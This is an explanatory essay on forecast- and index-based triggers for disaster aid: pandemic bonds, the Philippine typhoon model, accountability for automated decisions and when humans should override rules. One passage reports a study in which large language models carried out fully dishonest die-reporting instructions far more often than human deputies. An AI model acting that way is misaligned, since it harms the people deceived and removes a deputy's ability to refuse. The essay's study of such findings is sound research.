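Olga Jonas, an economist who spent more than three decades at the World Bank, became the best-known critic to argue that the bonds were "designed to fail". She told Alloway that the triggers "had to be late and they had to be convoluted" to make a payout less likely. She also thought the insurance was unnecessary, because the Bank already had billions of dollars it could spend in an emergency and a government that can borrow cheaply should do so before it buys insurance.

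The Center for Global Development's *A Good Idea Executed Badly* accepts much of this. The bonds insured about $430 million, but the Bank's yearly spending had changed by more than that in all but one of the previous nine years, so it could easily have borne the risk itself. The Center still defends tying payouts to a measured trigger. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, a Caribbean insurance fund announced a payout within hours, because the trigger was based mainly on the earthquake's magnitude. GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* makes a similar case, citing earthquake bonds in Peru and Mexico. Daniel Clarke, who co-wrote *Dull Disasters?*, argued in Devex's *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* for improving the facility instead of dropping it.

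The earthquake examples are weaker support than they look, because an earthquake does its damage at once and instruments measure its size within minutes. An epidemic starts small, so the best time to pay is when there is the least evidence that it will be severe. Better drafting could have removed the growth test or left China out of it, and shortened the wait, but it could not have made private insurance cheap for an event that happens every few years. Jonas is right about insuring the first weeks of an outbreak, and the Center's defence holds for rare disasters that can be measured quickly.

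The facility received $195.84 million, more than the $107.2 million its donors had paid in premiums. Bondholders earned $96 million in interest and lost $132.5 million of their capital. The gain doesn't show that the insurance was a good buy, because it depended on a once-in-a-century pandemic happening before the cover expired. The delay may have done less harm than it seems, because the Bank had already committed other money to the same countries. The payout averaged about $3 million for each of 64 countries, while the Bank planned to spend up to $160 billion on its wider response.

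### Discretion moved into the drafting

The Bank wanted automatic criteria partly to avoid political arguments over who should get money in a crisis. In one sense it succeeded, because AIR's rulings were final and binding, and AIR had no power to consider whether a country needed the money. But people had already made the important judgments by 2017, when they decided that an epidemic in one country would not count and that 12 weeks was an acceptable wait.

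The drafters' choices could matter more than anything officials decided later. They let Class A pay only a sixth of its value for a coronavirus. Without that limit, the same pandemic would have released $425 million, which is $229 million more than it did. The difference is nearly four times what the steering body paid out in all its decisions on Ebola. There may have been a good reason for the limit, since removing it would have raised the premiums. But the drafters set it when no coronavirus emergency was in the news, and the countries that would receive less had no part in the working group.

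Madhav and colleagues recommend that designers include the intended recipients from the start, and that everyone agree on which kinds of outbreak should and should not lead to a payout. If the drafters had asked officials in the DRC in 2017 about a long Ebola epidemic within the country, the gap in the trigger would have been plain before investors bought the bonds.

The World Bank did not renew the insurance. It now hosts the Pandemic Fund, which leaves more of the decision until an emergency occurs. Under the fund's published rules (Pandemic Fund, 2025), the main trigger is WHO's declaration of an international health emergency. The fund's board then considers whether to pay, and it can refuse. WHO can declare an emergency before an outbreak has killed hundreds of people, but the declaration is a judgment by officials under political pressure, who may become more or less willing to make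 it if money depends on it.

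## Who answers for the decision when a model makes it?

Critics of the pandemic bonds knew to blame the World Bank, because it had issued them. Responsibility is harder to assign when several organisations build and use a trigger together, and harder still when a computer works out part of the rule from past data. The Philippine Red Cross has used a trigger like that for typhoons since 2019.

People use "accountability" for almost anything good about an institution, so a narrow definition helps. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, such as bad publicity, but they must be possible.

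By this definition, an organisation that publishes its model's code is transparent but not yet accountable, because no particular forum has to examine the code. Consultation is not enough either, because people who give their views before a decision may have no chance to judge it afterwards.

Dutch municipalities used a system called SyRI to predict which welfare recipients were likely to commit fraud. Civil society groups sued the state, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague banned the system for breaching the European Convention on Human Rights. *The Changing Face of Accountability in Humanitarianism* (van den Homberg, Gevaert and Georgiadou, 2020) contrasts this case, which had a strong forum, with aid in poorer countries, where the actor is a mixture of agencies, companies and volunteers and the forum may be much weaker. The paper's main example is the Philippine typhoon trigger.

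### A model trained on 27 typhoons

The German and Philippine Red Cross brought in 510, the data team of the Netherlands Red Cross, to lead work on the trigger, according to Anticipation Hub's *Impact-based forecasting for typhoons in the Philippines*. The German foreign ministry funded the project.

The team trained its model on 27 past typhoons, using the number of houses completely destroyed in each municipality and about 40 predictors. Some predictors describe the storm, such as its track, wind speed and rainfall. Others describe the place, such as the steepness of the land, roof and wall materials, the poverty level and the share of young children and people over 60. The model learned to predict whether a municipality would lose more than 10% of its houses.

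When a new typhoon approaches, staff enter its forecast wind, track and rain, and the model sorts the municipalities again. The first version of the rule, described in PreventionWeb's *Philippines* (2019), was met if a forecast 72 hours before landfall showed that more than three municipalities would each lose over 10% of their houses. The Red Cross would then use the three days to strengthen roofs, help farmers harvest early and move livestock. Local committees chose which families would get help.

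People made several of the decisions that the model appears to make. The team had no municipal data on some kinds of vulnerability, so it used proxies, such as the number of households living rent-free as a sign of informal settlement. Red Cross staff compared the predictions with their own experience, which often led to changes in the model. Among candidate models, the team preferred one that raised more false alarms to one that had trouble identifying real damage.

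That preference is a value judgment, as is the choice of a threshold. Under Red Cross rules, the people choosing had fairly little to lose from a false alarm. The Philippine Red Cross would not have to return the money if the typhoon missed, and it prioritized measures that would be useful anyway. But van den Homberg and colleagues point out that false alarms could still make communities less willing to trust the next warning.

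### Who could question the designers?

The most powerful forum was a Validation Committee with members from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), its Climate Centre and national societies that used similar triggers. If it had rejected the plan, the model could not have released any money. The committee asked for minor changes and approved the plan in November 2019 for two years. This meets Bovens's definition, although people from the Red Cross movement were judging one another's work.

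Other forums had less direct power. The German foreign ministry asked for evaluations and could stop funding the work. 510 published its code and volunteered the model for review by academics and OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data. A working group that included the Philippine weather bureau, the civil defence office and the government's audit commission had some influence on the design. But the government did not use the model and so had no formal authority over it.

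People in the typhoon's path had the least power. Van den Homberg and colleagues write that the project had "no explicit downward accountability" while the team was creating the plan. Lead author Marc van den Homberg worked for 510, so this is an insider's admission. The team did hold workshops and focus groups about what help to offer, but nobody in a fishing village could reject the 10% threshold or demand a justification for it.

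Evaluators also collect feedback after an activation, which the article counts as accountability to communities. People can pass judgment this way, but any consequences depend on whether the agencies act on the feedback. Communities can stop trusting an agency, though a family that ignores the next warning may suffer more than the agency does. *Seeing Is Predicting* (Iazzolino, McGeer and Stremlau, 2022), a report on an Oxford workshop, recommends that agencies decide at the beginning of a project who will be accountable.

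### Typhoon Rai and the UN's version

In 2021 OCHA adopted the same model for a larger scheme. If the model predicted severe damage to at least 5,000 homes, the Central Emergency Response Fund would release up to $7.5 million to help more than 250,000 people. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Peer Review of 510's Typhoon Model and Its Use in the Philippines*, the payment was automatic once a forecast reached the threshold. OCHA chose the model partly because it was free and open, and the Red Cross already used it.

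The UN endorsed the plan in September 2021. Three months later Typhoon Rai killed hundreds of people and damaged 1.9 million homes, but the fund released nothing under the plan because the forecast did not reach the threshold in time. The storm had strengthened suddenly less than 24 hours before landfall, and weather models still struggle to predict such sudden strengthening.

Typhoon Goni had strengthened in the same way in 2020, before the UN adopted the model. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Model Report* (2022) reports that the model did not predict an extreme event until a few hours before Goni arrived. In 2019, Typhoon Phanfone reached the trigger only 12 hours before landfall, too late to act. Yet the UN's plan did not directly address sudden strengthening. Although nobody could have made the forecast accurate, the planners could have decided what to do if it failed.

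The reviewers also asked OCHA to clarify how much the decision depended on the model, and to describe in the plan any other considerations that could affect the decision. This matters for accountability because officials who treat the output as advice have to explain what they did with it, but if the output settles the matter, the people who adopted the model have to explain why they trusted it.

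Both organisations eventually added a way to act when the model is wrong. In September 2024 the Red Cross added a separate trigger based on the weather bureau's wind forecast. OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Framework Philippines* (2025) lets agencies release money up to the moment of landfall if the bureau reports sustained winds of at least 185 km/h, provided they agree to activate the plan. The UN added this second route nearly four years after Rai. Its agencies now have a decision to explain when the model alone would have withheld the money.

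### What happened when the Red Cross acted

The Red Cross trigger first went off for Typhoon Kammuri in December 2019, and again for Typhoon Paeng in October 2022. The forecast for Paeng left only 56 hours before landfall instead of the required 72. IFRC's *Philippines Typhoon Paeng EAP Early Action Update* records that the Philippine Red Cross requested and received an exception.

The more recent activations were small, according to figures in IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Annual 2024 Report* (2025) and *Early Action Protocol 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

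| Typhoon | Homes strengthened | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Yinxing, November 2024 | 17 | German government and German Red Cross |
| Man-yi, November 2024 | 124 | German government and German Red Cross |
| Ragasa, September 2025 | 24 | American and German Red Cross |
| Fung-wong, November 2025 | 176 | IFRC emergency fund |

The weather bureau's wind forecast, not the learned model, set off the trigger for Typhoon Fung-wong. According to IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Activation Report* (2026), the Philippine Red Cross requested money on 6 November and received it on 11 November, two days after the typhoon struck. In the meantime, its local branches used their own funds and bought materials on credit.

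The report's installation rate of 93% is the 176 kits installed divided by the 189 handed out. The Red Cross had planned to strengthen 224 homes, so it reached 79% of its target. In a later survey of 155 households, 78% said their roof was intact or had only minor damage. Observers also saw less damage on houses with kits than on neighbouring houses without them, but the survey had no comparison group to show how much the kits had helped.

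### Many hands or no hands?

A family that lost its home to Typhoon Rai could have asked several organisations why no early aid arrived. Meteorologists supplied the storm forecast, 510 used it to predict damage, OCHA chose the threshold with 510's help, and senior UN officials endorsed the plan. Each could truthfully answer that the result also depended on others.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He wanted to ask what each person had contributed to the decision and whether they had a good excuse, such as unavoidable ignorance. He rejected automatically blaming whoever is at the top, since that person may have had little to do with the decision, and blaming the organisation as a whole, since that lets its members escape blame too easily.

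Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough. But a machine that keeps learning after release may come to follow rules that nobody wrote or foresaw. If it then causes harm, its makers and users may have done nothing careless. Blaming them would then be unjust, and there would be no one else to blame.

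Some philosophers deny that the technology creates a responsibility gap. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), Deborah Johnson argues that whether anyone is responsible for these machines will depend on the rules and practices people adopt. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that our ways of holding others responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology.

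Part of the disagreement is about what responsibility means. A company can accept a duty to explain a machine's mistakes and compensate the victims even if none of its staff deserves moral blame. If Matthias is right, it is harder to find someone who deserves blame, but a government or donor can still decide in advance who must explain mistakes and compensate victims.

His argument also fits the typhoon model poorly. Its developers decide when to retrain it and release a new version, and it does not rewrite itself during a storm. Earlier storms had shown how it could fail. Thompson's approach is more useful because it leads to a specific question about each participant. The meteorologists have a good excuse, given the limits of their science. The people who approved a plan with no provision for sudden strengthening have a weaker one, because Goni had revealed the problem the year before.

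### Blaming the nearest person

Automation can also direct blame towards the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control, which protects the system's reputation. The phrase comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A pressure relief valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the operators relied on an indirect reading that was wrong. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor core melted.

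Newspapers mainly blamed human error. The presidential commission that investigated found deeper problems with the plant, but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that this account gave too little attention to the designers who left out the indicator, the managers who put up with faulty equipment and the regulators who neglected maintenance.

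Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation, while prosecutors did not charge the company. That difference alone does not prove she was a moral crumple zone, because she had a duty to watch the road. Applying the idea fairly requires working out how much control each person had, and the organisation that designed the system often holds the evidence.

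In the Philippines, local Red Cross staff and the committees that choose families are probably most at risk of this kind of blame. A family left off the list can complain to a local committee member but is unlikely to know who chose the 10% threshold. During Fung-wong, workers fitted roof kits in strong wind and rain, and left some unused because the weather became too dangerous. A report that mentioned only the missed target could have made the local branches seem slow.

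In their review, the IFRC and its partners found that the 72-hour trigger left little time to prepare and that weekend bank transfers had delayed the money. They considered activating the plan four or five days ahead but decided that forecasts were too uncertain that early. They also criticised weak feedback mechanisms for communities. About 1,000 Swiss francs, or 5% of the activation budget, was allocated to community engagement and feedback.

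### Experiments on delegation

In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested whether people can avoid blame by giving a decision to someone else. One player could give all four players 5 points each, or give himself and a deputy 9 each and the other two players 1 each. He could also let the deputy choose. Afterwards, one of the two players with no say could pay to take points from the others.

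When the deputy chose the unfair split, the punishment fell mainly on the deputy rather than on the player who had delegated. Players also delegated more often when punishment was possible, which suggests that many did so to avoid it. Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman found in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (2013) that delegating shifted the blame even when the deputy could choose only between two unfair splits. That result supports Elish's concern, because people punished someone who could not have produced a fair outcome.

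The deputies in these experiments were people who could lose points, so the results do not show whom victims would blame when the decision is made by a typhoon model, which cannot be penalized. Victims might blame the people who adopted the model, a nearby official or nobody. The experiments do give agencies a reason to name in advance the person who will answer for a trigger if it fails.

Delegating to a machine can also change what people ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, mostly using a simple test of honesty. Participants saw die rolls and earned more money if they reported higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways:

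- **Explicit rules:** they told the machine what to report for each roll.
- **Training data:** they chose which examples of honest or dishonest reporting it would learn from.
- **A goal:** they set it somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

About 95% of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, compared with about 75% of those who wrote explicit rules for a machine and 12% to 16% of those who set it a goal. People who chose its training data fell between those last two groups. An earlier version of the paper, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that the effect occurred whether people had to delegate or could choose to. One likely explanation is that a person who asks for maximum profit never has to tell the machine to lie.

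The team also compared human deputies with large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. The models were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Newer models may behave differently, but the result shows that replacing a person with a machine can remove one safeguard, the possibility that the person may refuse.

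A game that rewards cheating is only a rough guide to how aid officials behave when they set up a typhoon trigger, because they don't pocket the money. It is more relevant to how their instructions should be written. An official who has to write down "10% of houses in three municipalities" cannot easily hide what the system will do, while an instruction to "make the best use of the budget" would leave much more room to hide it.

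### A written rule or an unrecorded delay?

Defenders of triggers can fairly point out that it was no easier to hold anyone to account without them. In Somalia, donors waited through 11 months of warnings without breaking any rule, so critics had no particular decision to challenge. With a trigger, an outsider can at least compare the forecast with the threshold and see whether the agency did what it had promised.

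People can also find out that a written rule is wrong and change it. After the 2022 activation, a Red Cross workshop concluded that the typhoon trigger was too high, which led to a revised version in 2024. In February 2025, the Philippine Red Cross reviewed occasions in 2024 when it had not acted. Such a review is much easier when a written rule states when the agency should act.

The new rule, in IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Summary* (2024), lowers the old requirement from more than three municipalities to at least three. It also allows the Red Cross to act if the model predicts enough destruction across the country with enough confidence:

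| Minimum chance | Houses completely destroyed | Implied minimum average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | more than 200,000 | 100,000 |
| 60% | more than 160,000 | 96,000 |
| 70% | more than 90,000 | 63,000 |
| 80% | more than 50,000 | 40,000 |

The last column multiplies the first two to give the lowest average loss consistent with each forecast. It shows that the Red Cross will act on a smaller expected loss when it is more certain of a disaster. That suggests some concern about false alarms, even though the original team had preferred them to misses. There may be a good explanation, but an outsider can find the apparent tension in a few minutes and ask about it, which nobody could do if a donor kept its reasons for waiting private.

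The advantage is smaller when the rule is complicated. The 2024 protocol has three alternative triggers, and a Red Cross working group can approve action under additional conditions. Having several routes to action makes a miss less likely, but may make it harder to establish afterwards who should have acted. A learned model adds to the difficulty, because outsiders can read the threshold without understanding why the model predicted a certain number of destroyed houses.

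A clear rule also does not give anyone the right to challenge it. Malawi's policy had precise thresholds but no agreed process for reviewing the result. In the Philippines, the Red Cross took almost two years to revise a trigger that its own staff had found too high, and the people waiting for help had no formal way to speed up the revision.

Elected governments could eventually answer for these decisions. In September 2025 the Philippines passed a "State of Imminent Disaster" law, which the United Nations describes as a landmark step towards acting on forecasts. The provinces of Quirino and Quezon are discussing whether to pay for roof strengthening from their own budgets. If they do, voters and auditors could question provincial officials about a false alarm or a miss. In 2020, van den Homberg and colleagues found that government agencies were reluctant to adopt forecast-based funding because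 mistakes would expose them to this kind of public scrutiny.

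## When should people be able to override the trigger?

An override is a human decision to pay or withhold money against what the trigger prescribes. The Red Cross ideal excludes overrides. According to Anticipation Hub's *Red Cross Red Crescent FbF Practitioners Manual*, when a forecast reaches the threshold, "ideally there are no more decisions to take."

Agencies and insurers have still kept several ways to depart from the rule. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives two reasons why a court might want to let judges override an algorithm: the data may contain errors, or a case may have unusual features. Both problems also occur in humanitarian aid. Malawi's drought model was based on the wrong variety of maize, and a closed border can cause hunger even when the rains are good.

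An override to pay remedies a miss by releasing money even though the index has not reached the threshold. It benefits the people who need help, and may also benefit an insurer that wants to protect its reputation. Whoever supplies the money bears the cost, including other policyholders if premiums rise.

An override to withhold lets an official guard against false alarms by stopping a payment after the index has reached the threshold. The fund keeps the money for the next disaster, and the official is less likely to be accused of waste. If the official is wrong, people in the path of the storm go without that money.

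Officials also have different evidence when deciding to pay than when deciding to withhold a payment. They can decide to pay after a disaster, when someone can inspect the fields. Withholding saves something only if they decide before the disaster, usually based on a newer forecast. Hungry people can also ask for a payment, but they may never learn that somebody stopped one.

### Paying by favour

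In 2013 about 20,000 Ethiopian farmers in 80 villages had drought insurance through R4, a scheme run by the World Food Programme (WFP) and Oxfam America. The rainfall index triggered payouts in 13 villages, where 3,571 farmers received $27,138, or less than $8 each. According to WFP and Oxfam America's *R4 Rural Resilience Initiative*, farmers in 22 other villages also reported too little rain but got no payout. Researchers visited eight of those villages to find out why.

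When an index fails like this, an insurer or a charity sometimes makes an ex gratia payment as a favour. The geographer Leigh Johnson, who studies disaster insurance, examines this practice in *Paying ex gratia* (2021). *Innovations in Index Insurance*, from the MRR Innovation Lab at the University of California, Davis, points out a drawback for farmers, who cannot know whether the provider will be as generous next time.

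People who can press for a favour are also more likely to get one. Malawi's government could take its case to the board of African Risk Capacity (ARC), but a village in Ethiopia has no comparable body to approach. Columbia SIPA (2026), drawing on interviews at 18 institutions, reports that farmers have little recourse when a payout differs from what they expected.

Bergsvik and Kloppenburg, in *The depoliticization of climate disasters*, call ARC's payment to Malawi "non-contractual", although ARC insisted that it was not a favour. The distinction matters to the next government with a faulty index, which can cite the payment as a precedent if it was a contractual correction but has no claim to similar treatment if it was a favour.

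R4 later set money aside for such cases. In the 2015 drought, the index reached its maximum in many villages, but payouts were small because farmers had asked for most of their cover to apply to the end of the season. *25,000 Insured Ethiopian Farmers Receive Payments for El Niño Droughts*, from IRI, a climate research institute at Columbia University, reports that a special "basis risk" fund added to the insurance money. PreventionWeb's *Insurance to withstand drought* adds that the fund protected farmers while R4 phased in an untested satellite index. The World Bank's pandemic facility had a larger fund of this kind, called the cash window, which paid for Ebola outbreaks that the facility's insurance did not cover. Such a fund makes money available before the index fails, but someone still has to decide which failures to compensate.

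### A right to a ground check

An audit rule goes further, because it gives the people affected the right to start the process and sets in advance what evidence will decide the outcome. MRR Innovation Lab recommends that insurers include one in their contracts. Farmers who think the index has missed a loss notify the insurer, which must then send an agronomist to cut and measure samples of the ripe crop on local farms. If the average yield in the zone is below the contract's threshold, the insurer pays every covered farmer there.

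An insurance contract in Tanzania was to pay farmers when estimated yields fell below 60% of their historical average. If there was no payout, farmers could complain by text message, and the company would have to carry out an audit if more than 30% of them did. The research team expected even this index, which combined several measures, to miss severe losses 13% of the time, according to MRR Innovation Lab's *An Audit Rule to Protect Farmers in Case an Insurance Index Fails*.

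An audit costs money, so the insurer has to include it in the premium. Flatnes, Carter and Mercovich (2018), in *Improving the quality of index insurance with a satellite-based conditional audit contract*, estimated whether farmers would find it worth paying for. They asked 323 rice farmers in north-eastern Tanzania about their harvests from 2003 to 2012, matched the answers to satellite data, and simulated three contracts:

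| Contract | Estimated share of farmers who would buy it |
|---|---|
| Measure yields on the ground every season | 16% |
| Satellite index only | 22% or 27% (the paper gives both) |
| Satellite index, with an audit when it seems to have failed | 36% |

Auditing every year was the least popular option because farmers would have to pay for an audit even in good years. Occasional audits removed more than half of the harm from index errors and cost less than annual measurement. But no farmer in the study bought a contract, and the results depend on people's memories of harvests up to ten years earlier.

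Zambia's government has run index insurance for small farmers since the 2017–18 season, and IRI studied how audits might improve it. Weather insurance alone would have covered about 30% of the risks that farmers reported from past years. Adding audits would have raised that to 50–60% and increased total claims by about 25%.

IRI proposed deciding where to audit by asking the agriculture ministry's local officers. More than 300 of them had reported on conditions in their districts during the 2021–22 season. In 25 districts, officers described conditions as much worse than usual although the weather index would not have triggered a payout. Yields turned out to be low enough for a payout in about half of those districts, and the other reports were false alarms. The officers did find flood damage that the index had missed.

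Crop-cutting has its own errors. In the Zambian data, yields often varied more within a district than between districts, so the result could depend on which fields the agronomist sampled. It is also slow, and results from a full national survey may arrive four or five months after the harvest, too late for many of the expenses farmers need to cover. Kenyan herders have had a similar problem with livestock insurance. Devex's *Is insurance the answer for pastoralists* reports that mathenge, a drought-resistant plant that animals cannot eat, can make land look green from space, and that checks on the ground can delay payments.

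### Stopping aid that is already on its way

Red Cross protocols with more than three days' lead time normally include a stop mechanism, which lets staff halt the work if the forecast changes. The protocol for cyclones in Madagascar has a preliminary stage up to seven days ahead. It activates fully when the national weather service forecasts landfall within 48 to 72 hours with winds above 118 km/h. Staff then recheck the forecast 24 to 48 hours before landfall and can send supplies back to the warehouse.

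An agency loses the option to call off its response once local people know that help is coming. Anticipation Hub's *Getting ahead of Tropical Cyclone Gezani in Madagascar* explains that the Red Cross does not stop after that point because doing so could cause social tension. Any override therefore has to come before the agency promises help, when the forecast may still be uncertain. Gezani struck in February 2026 and killed at least 31 people, so stopping would have been a serious mistake.

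The same cyclone then headed for Mozambique, where the Red Cross had planned to help 10,000 people. Volunteers began with "no regret" actions, which are worth doing even if the disaster never comes. They spread warnings and handed out materials to strengthen houses and schools. When the forecast weakened for the district concerned, the Red Cross cancelled further work, leaving the distribution of soap, buckets and other hygiene supplies unfinished, according to Anticipation Hub's *The Mozambique Red Cross Society implements anticipatory actions ahead of the impacts*.

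The no-regret principle reduces the losses from a false alarm, so there is less to gain from stopping. A strengthened roof, for example, will still be useful in the next storm. The principle works less well for perishable food or for an evacuation, which costs people several days' income whether or not the storm arrives.

Paying in stages also limits the damage from a false alarm. Bergsvik and Kloppenburg describe a pilot insurance scheme for cooperatives in Fiji that pays up to 20% of the insured sum two or three days before a cyclone makes landfall. Any remaining payment follows once the final storm track is known.

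False alarms are common enough for these arrangements to matter. IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025) covers a simplified type of Red Cross protocol with a budget of about 200,000 Swiss francs. National societies had activated five of these protocols by June 2025, and the expected disaster occurred in only three cases. In two of those three, the activation came much closer to the event than planned. Officials with the power to stop an activation might have saved some money in the two false alarms, but late activation was the more urgent problem in the other cases.

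### How often must an override be right?

Let *p* be the probability that an override is right, *G* the gain when it is right and *L* the loss when it is wrong. On average, an override brings *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is positive only if

*p*/(1 − *p*) > *L*/*G*

If a wrong override does twice as much harm as a right one does good (*L* = 2*G*), overrides help on average only when the official's chance of being right, *p*, is above 2/3. An official who was right 60% of the time would do harm on average, since 0.6*G* − 0.4 × 2*G* = −0.2*G*.

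The *p* in this formula applies only to cases where the official departs from the trigger. An official who agrees with the trigger in 95 cases out of 100 may look reliable and still be wrong in most of the other five.

In the earlier drought example, aid cost $10 million whether it came early or late. If a drought came, early aid prevented $40 million of losses and late aid prevented $15 million. The table applies the condition to three kinds of override, with amounts in millions of dollars.

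| Override | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Must be right more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay early, without waiting for the harvest | 25 | 10 | 29% of the time |
| Pay late, after the harvest | 5 | 10 | 67% |
| Withhold early aid | 10 | 25 | 71% |

The gain from paying early is 25 rather than 30 because late aid would otherwise have brought a net benefit of 5. On these figures, an official needs to be much surer to stop a payment than to add one in time. The table may even understate the case for paying, because it counts all money spent in a good year as wasted, though poor families would still have some use for it.

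The Zambian officers were right about half the time. If late aid had these costs and benefits, paying on their word alone would have lost an average of $2.5 million per district (half of $5 million minus half of $10 million). If agronomists had checked each report first and made no mistakes, payments would have gained an average of $2.5 million per district, minus the cost of the check. An audit rule can therefore use complaints that are too unreliable to justify a payment by themselves.

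The formula leaves out the cost of a weaker commitment. If officials can withhold money, agencies and families cannot fully count on it, even in years when nobody uses the power. Let *q* be the share of seasons with an override and *K* the yearly cost of that doubt. The power is worth having only if

*q*[*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*] > *K*

Suppose officials override the trigger and withhold early aid once in ten seasons, and are right 80% of the time. If a correct override gains $10 million and a wrong one loses $25 million, each override gains an average of $3 million (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 25), or $300,000 per season. The agency would be better off without the power to override if doubt about whether aid will arrive does more than $300,000 of harm per season.

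Letting people approve a payout when the trigger hasn't been met doesn't weaken the original promise to pay when it has, but it makes insurance harder to price and gives governments less reason to buy it. In the off-switch game, a model from AI safety research, how much reason a machine has to let a person switch it off depends on how reliable that person's judgment is.

### Making it costly to depart from the rule

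Monetary policy has the same problem of time inconsistency, because a government may promise low inflation and later want to break the promise to reduce unemployment. Susanne Lohmann, in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), proposed handing the decision to a central banker who cares more about inflation than the government does, while letting the government overrule the banker if it accepts a fixed penalty. The government will then tolerate small disagreements and step in only when the banker's policy is badly wrong for the circumstances.

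Suppose the harm from a wrong payment grows with the square of the error, so that a payment $1 million too low does 1 unit of harm and a payment $4 million too low does 16. If an override places a burden on officials equal to 9 units of harm, they will use it only for errors above $3 million. They would have a reason to reopen every payment if there were no burden, and would leave even a $9 million error alone if the burden were 100 units.

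In Lohmann's model, the government never has to overrule the banker, because the banker sees a large shock coming and gives way just enough to avoid being overruled. A rainfall index cannot adjust itself, so in aid somebody would sometimes have to use the override clause. People can then rewrite the trigger to include the exception, as OCHA did in the Philippines when it added wind speed as another way to activate the trigger.

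An agency could discourage unnecessary overrides by requiring a published explanation, the agreement of several organisations, or a review of every override a year later. *The Economics of Contract Quality* (Carter, 2019) includes penalties to discourage farmers from requesting unnecessary audits. The burden has to fall on the person who decides, and they have to be able to bear it. A deposit that an insurance company would hardly notice could prevent poor farmers from reporting a real loss. The Tanzanian rule avoids this by requiring many complaints instead of money.

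Some Red Cross protocols have an escape clause without clear terms for using it. IFRC's review calls for guidance on whether a national society may activate a simplified protocol when the formal trigger has not been met, who has the authority to decide, and what information they need. Without such terms, an override may depend on how confident a national society feels about asking for one.

### Discretion within limits

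A donor may want local staff to use what they know but suspect they will ask for too much. Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in work from 1977 and 1984. In his model, a principal (here the donor) lacks information that an agent (the local office) has, so it lets the agent choose within a permitted range. The more closely their aims agree, the wider the range should be. Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek, in *Optimal Delegation* (2008), worked out more generally when a single range is best and when the principal should leave gaps in it.

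Suppose the right payment is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10 million. The local office knows the right figure but always wants somewhat more. To minimise the average squared error, the donor should let the office choose any sum up to a cap of $10 million minus the extra amount the office wants. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) in millions of dollars.

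| Extra the office wants | Best cap | Error with free choice | Error with the cap | Error with a fixed payment of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

When the office wants only $1 million extra, almost any freedom to choose the amount is better than a fixed sum. At $4 million, free choice is worse than a fixed sum, and even the best cap is only slightly better than a fixed sum. At $5 million or more, the donor should fix the sum.

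The right limit depends on which way people are biased. A cap restrains an office that asks for too much. In Somalia the donors delayed, so a minimum payment that they could not reduce would have been more useful. A donor could also guarantee the trigger's payment and let local staff add to it up to a cap.

### What happens when people override algorithms

The theory depends on *p*, and there is little evidence on how often overrides of aid triggers are right. Researchers have studied the question more closely in American courts, where judges often see an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date.

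*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, 2023) compares the results of each judge's pretrial release decisions with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers had to estimate it. They could do this because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so lenient judges released people much like those stricter judges detained.

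Of the 62 judges in the study, about 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than if they had chosen at random. The other 10%, only about six judges, did better than the algorithm. They seem to have known which additional facts mattered. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, they were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating conditions or violent charges against an adult.

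A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a result more favourable to judges. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues compared cases in which a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, but replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate. The two studies covered different courts and algorithms, so neither gives a general value for *p*.

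People may also override an algorithm because they have another aim. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing. They found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges often departed from the scores to be lenient with young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend but whom courts have long considered less blameworthy. Counting all those departures as errors would ignore the judges' reason for them. Aid officials may likewise have good reasons unrelated to the weather for overriding a trigger, such as a risk that an armed group will seize the aid.

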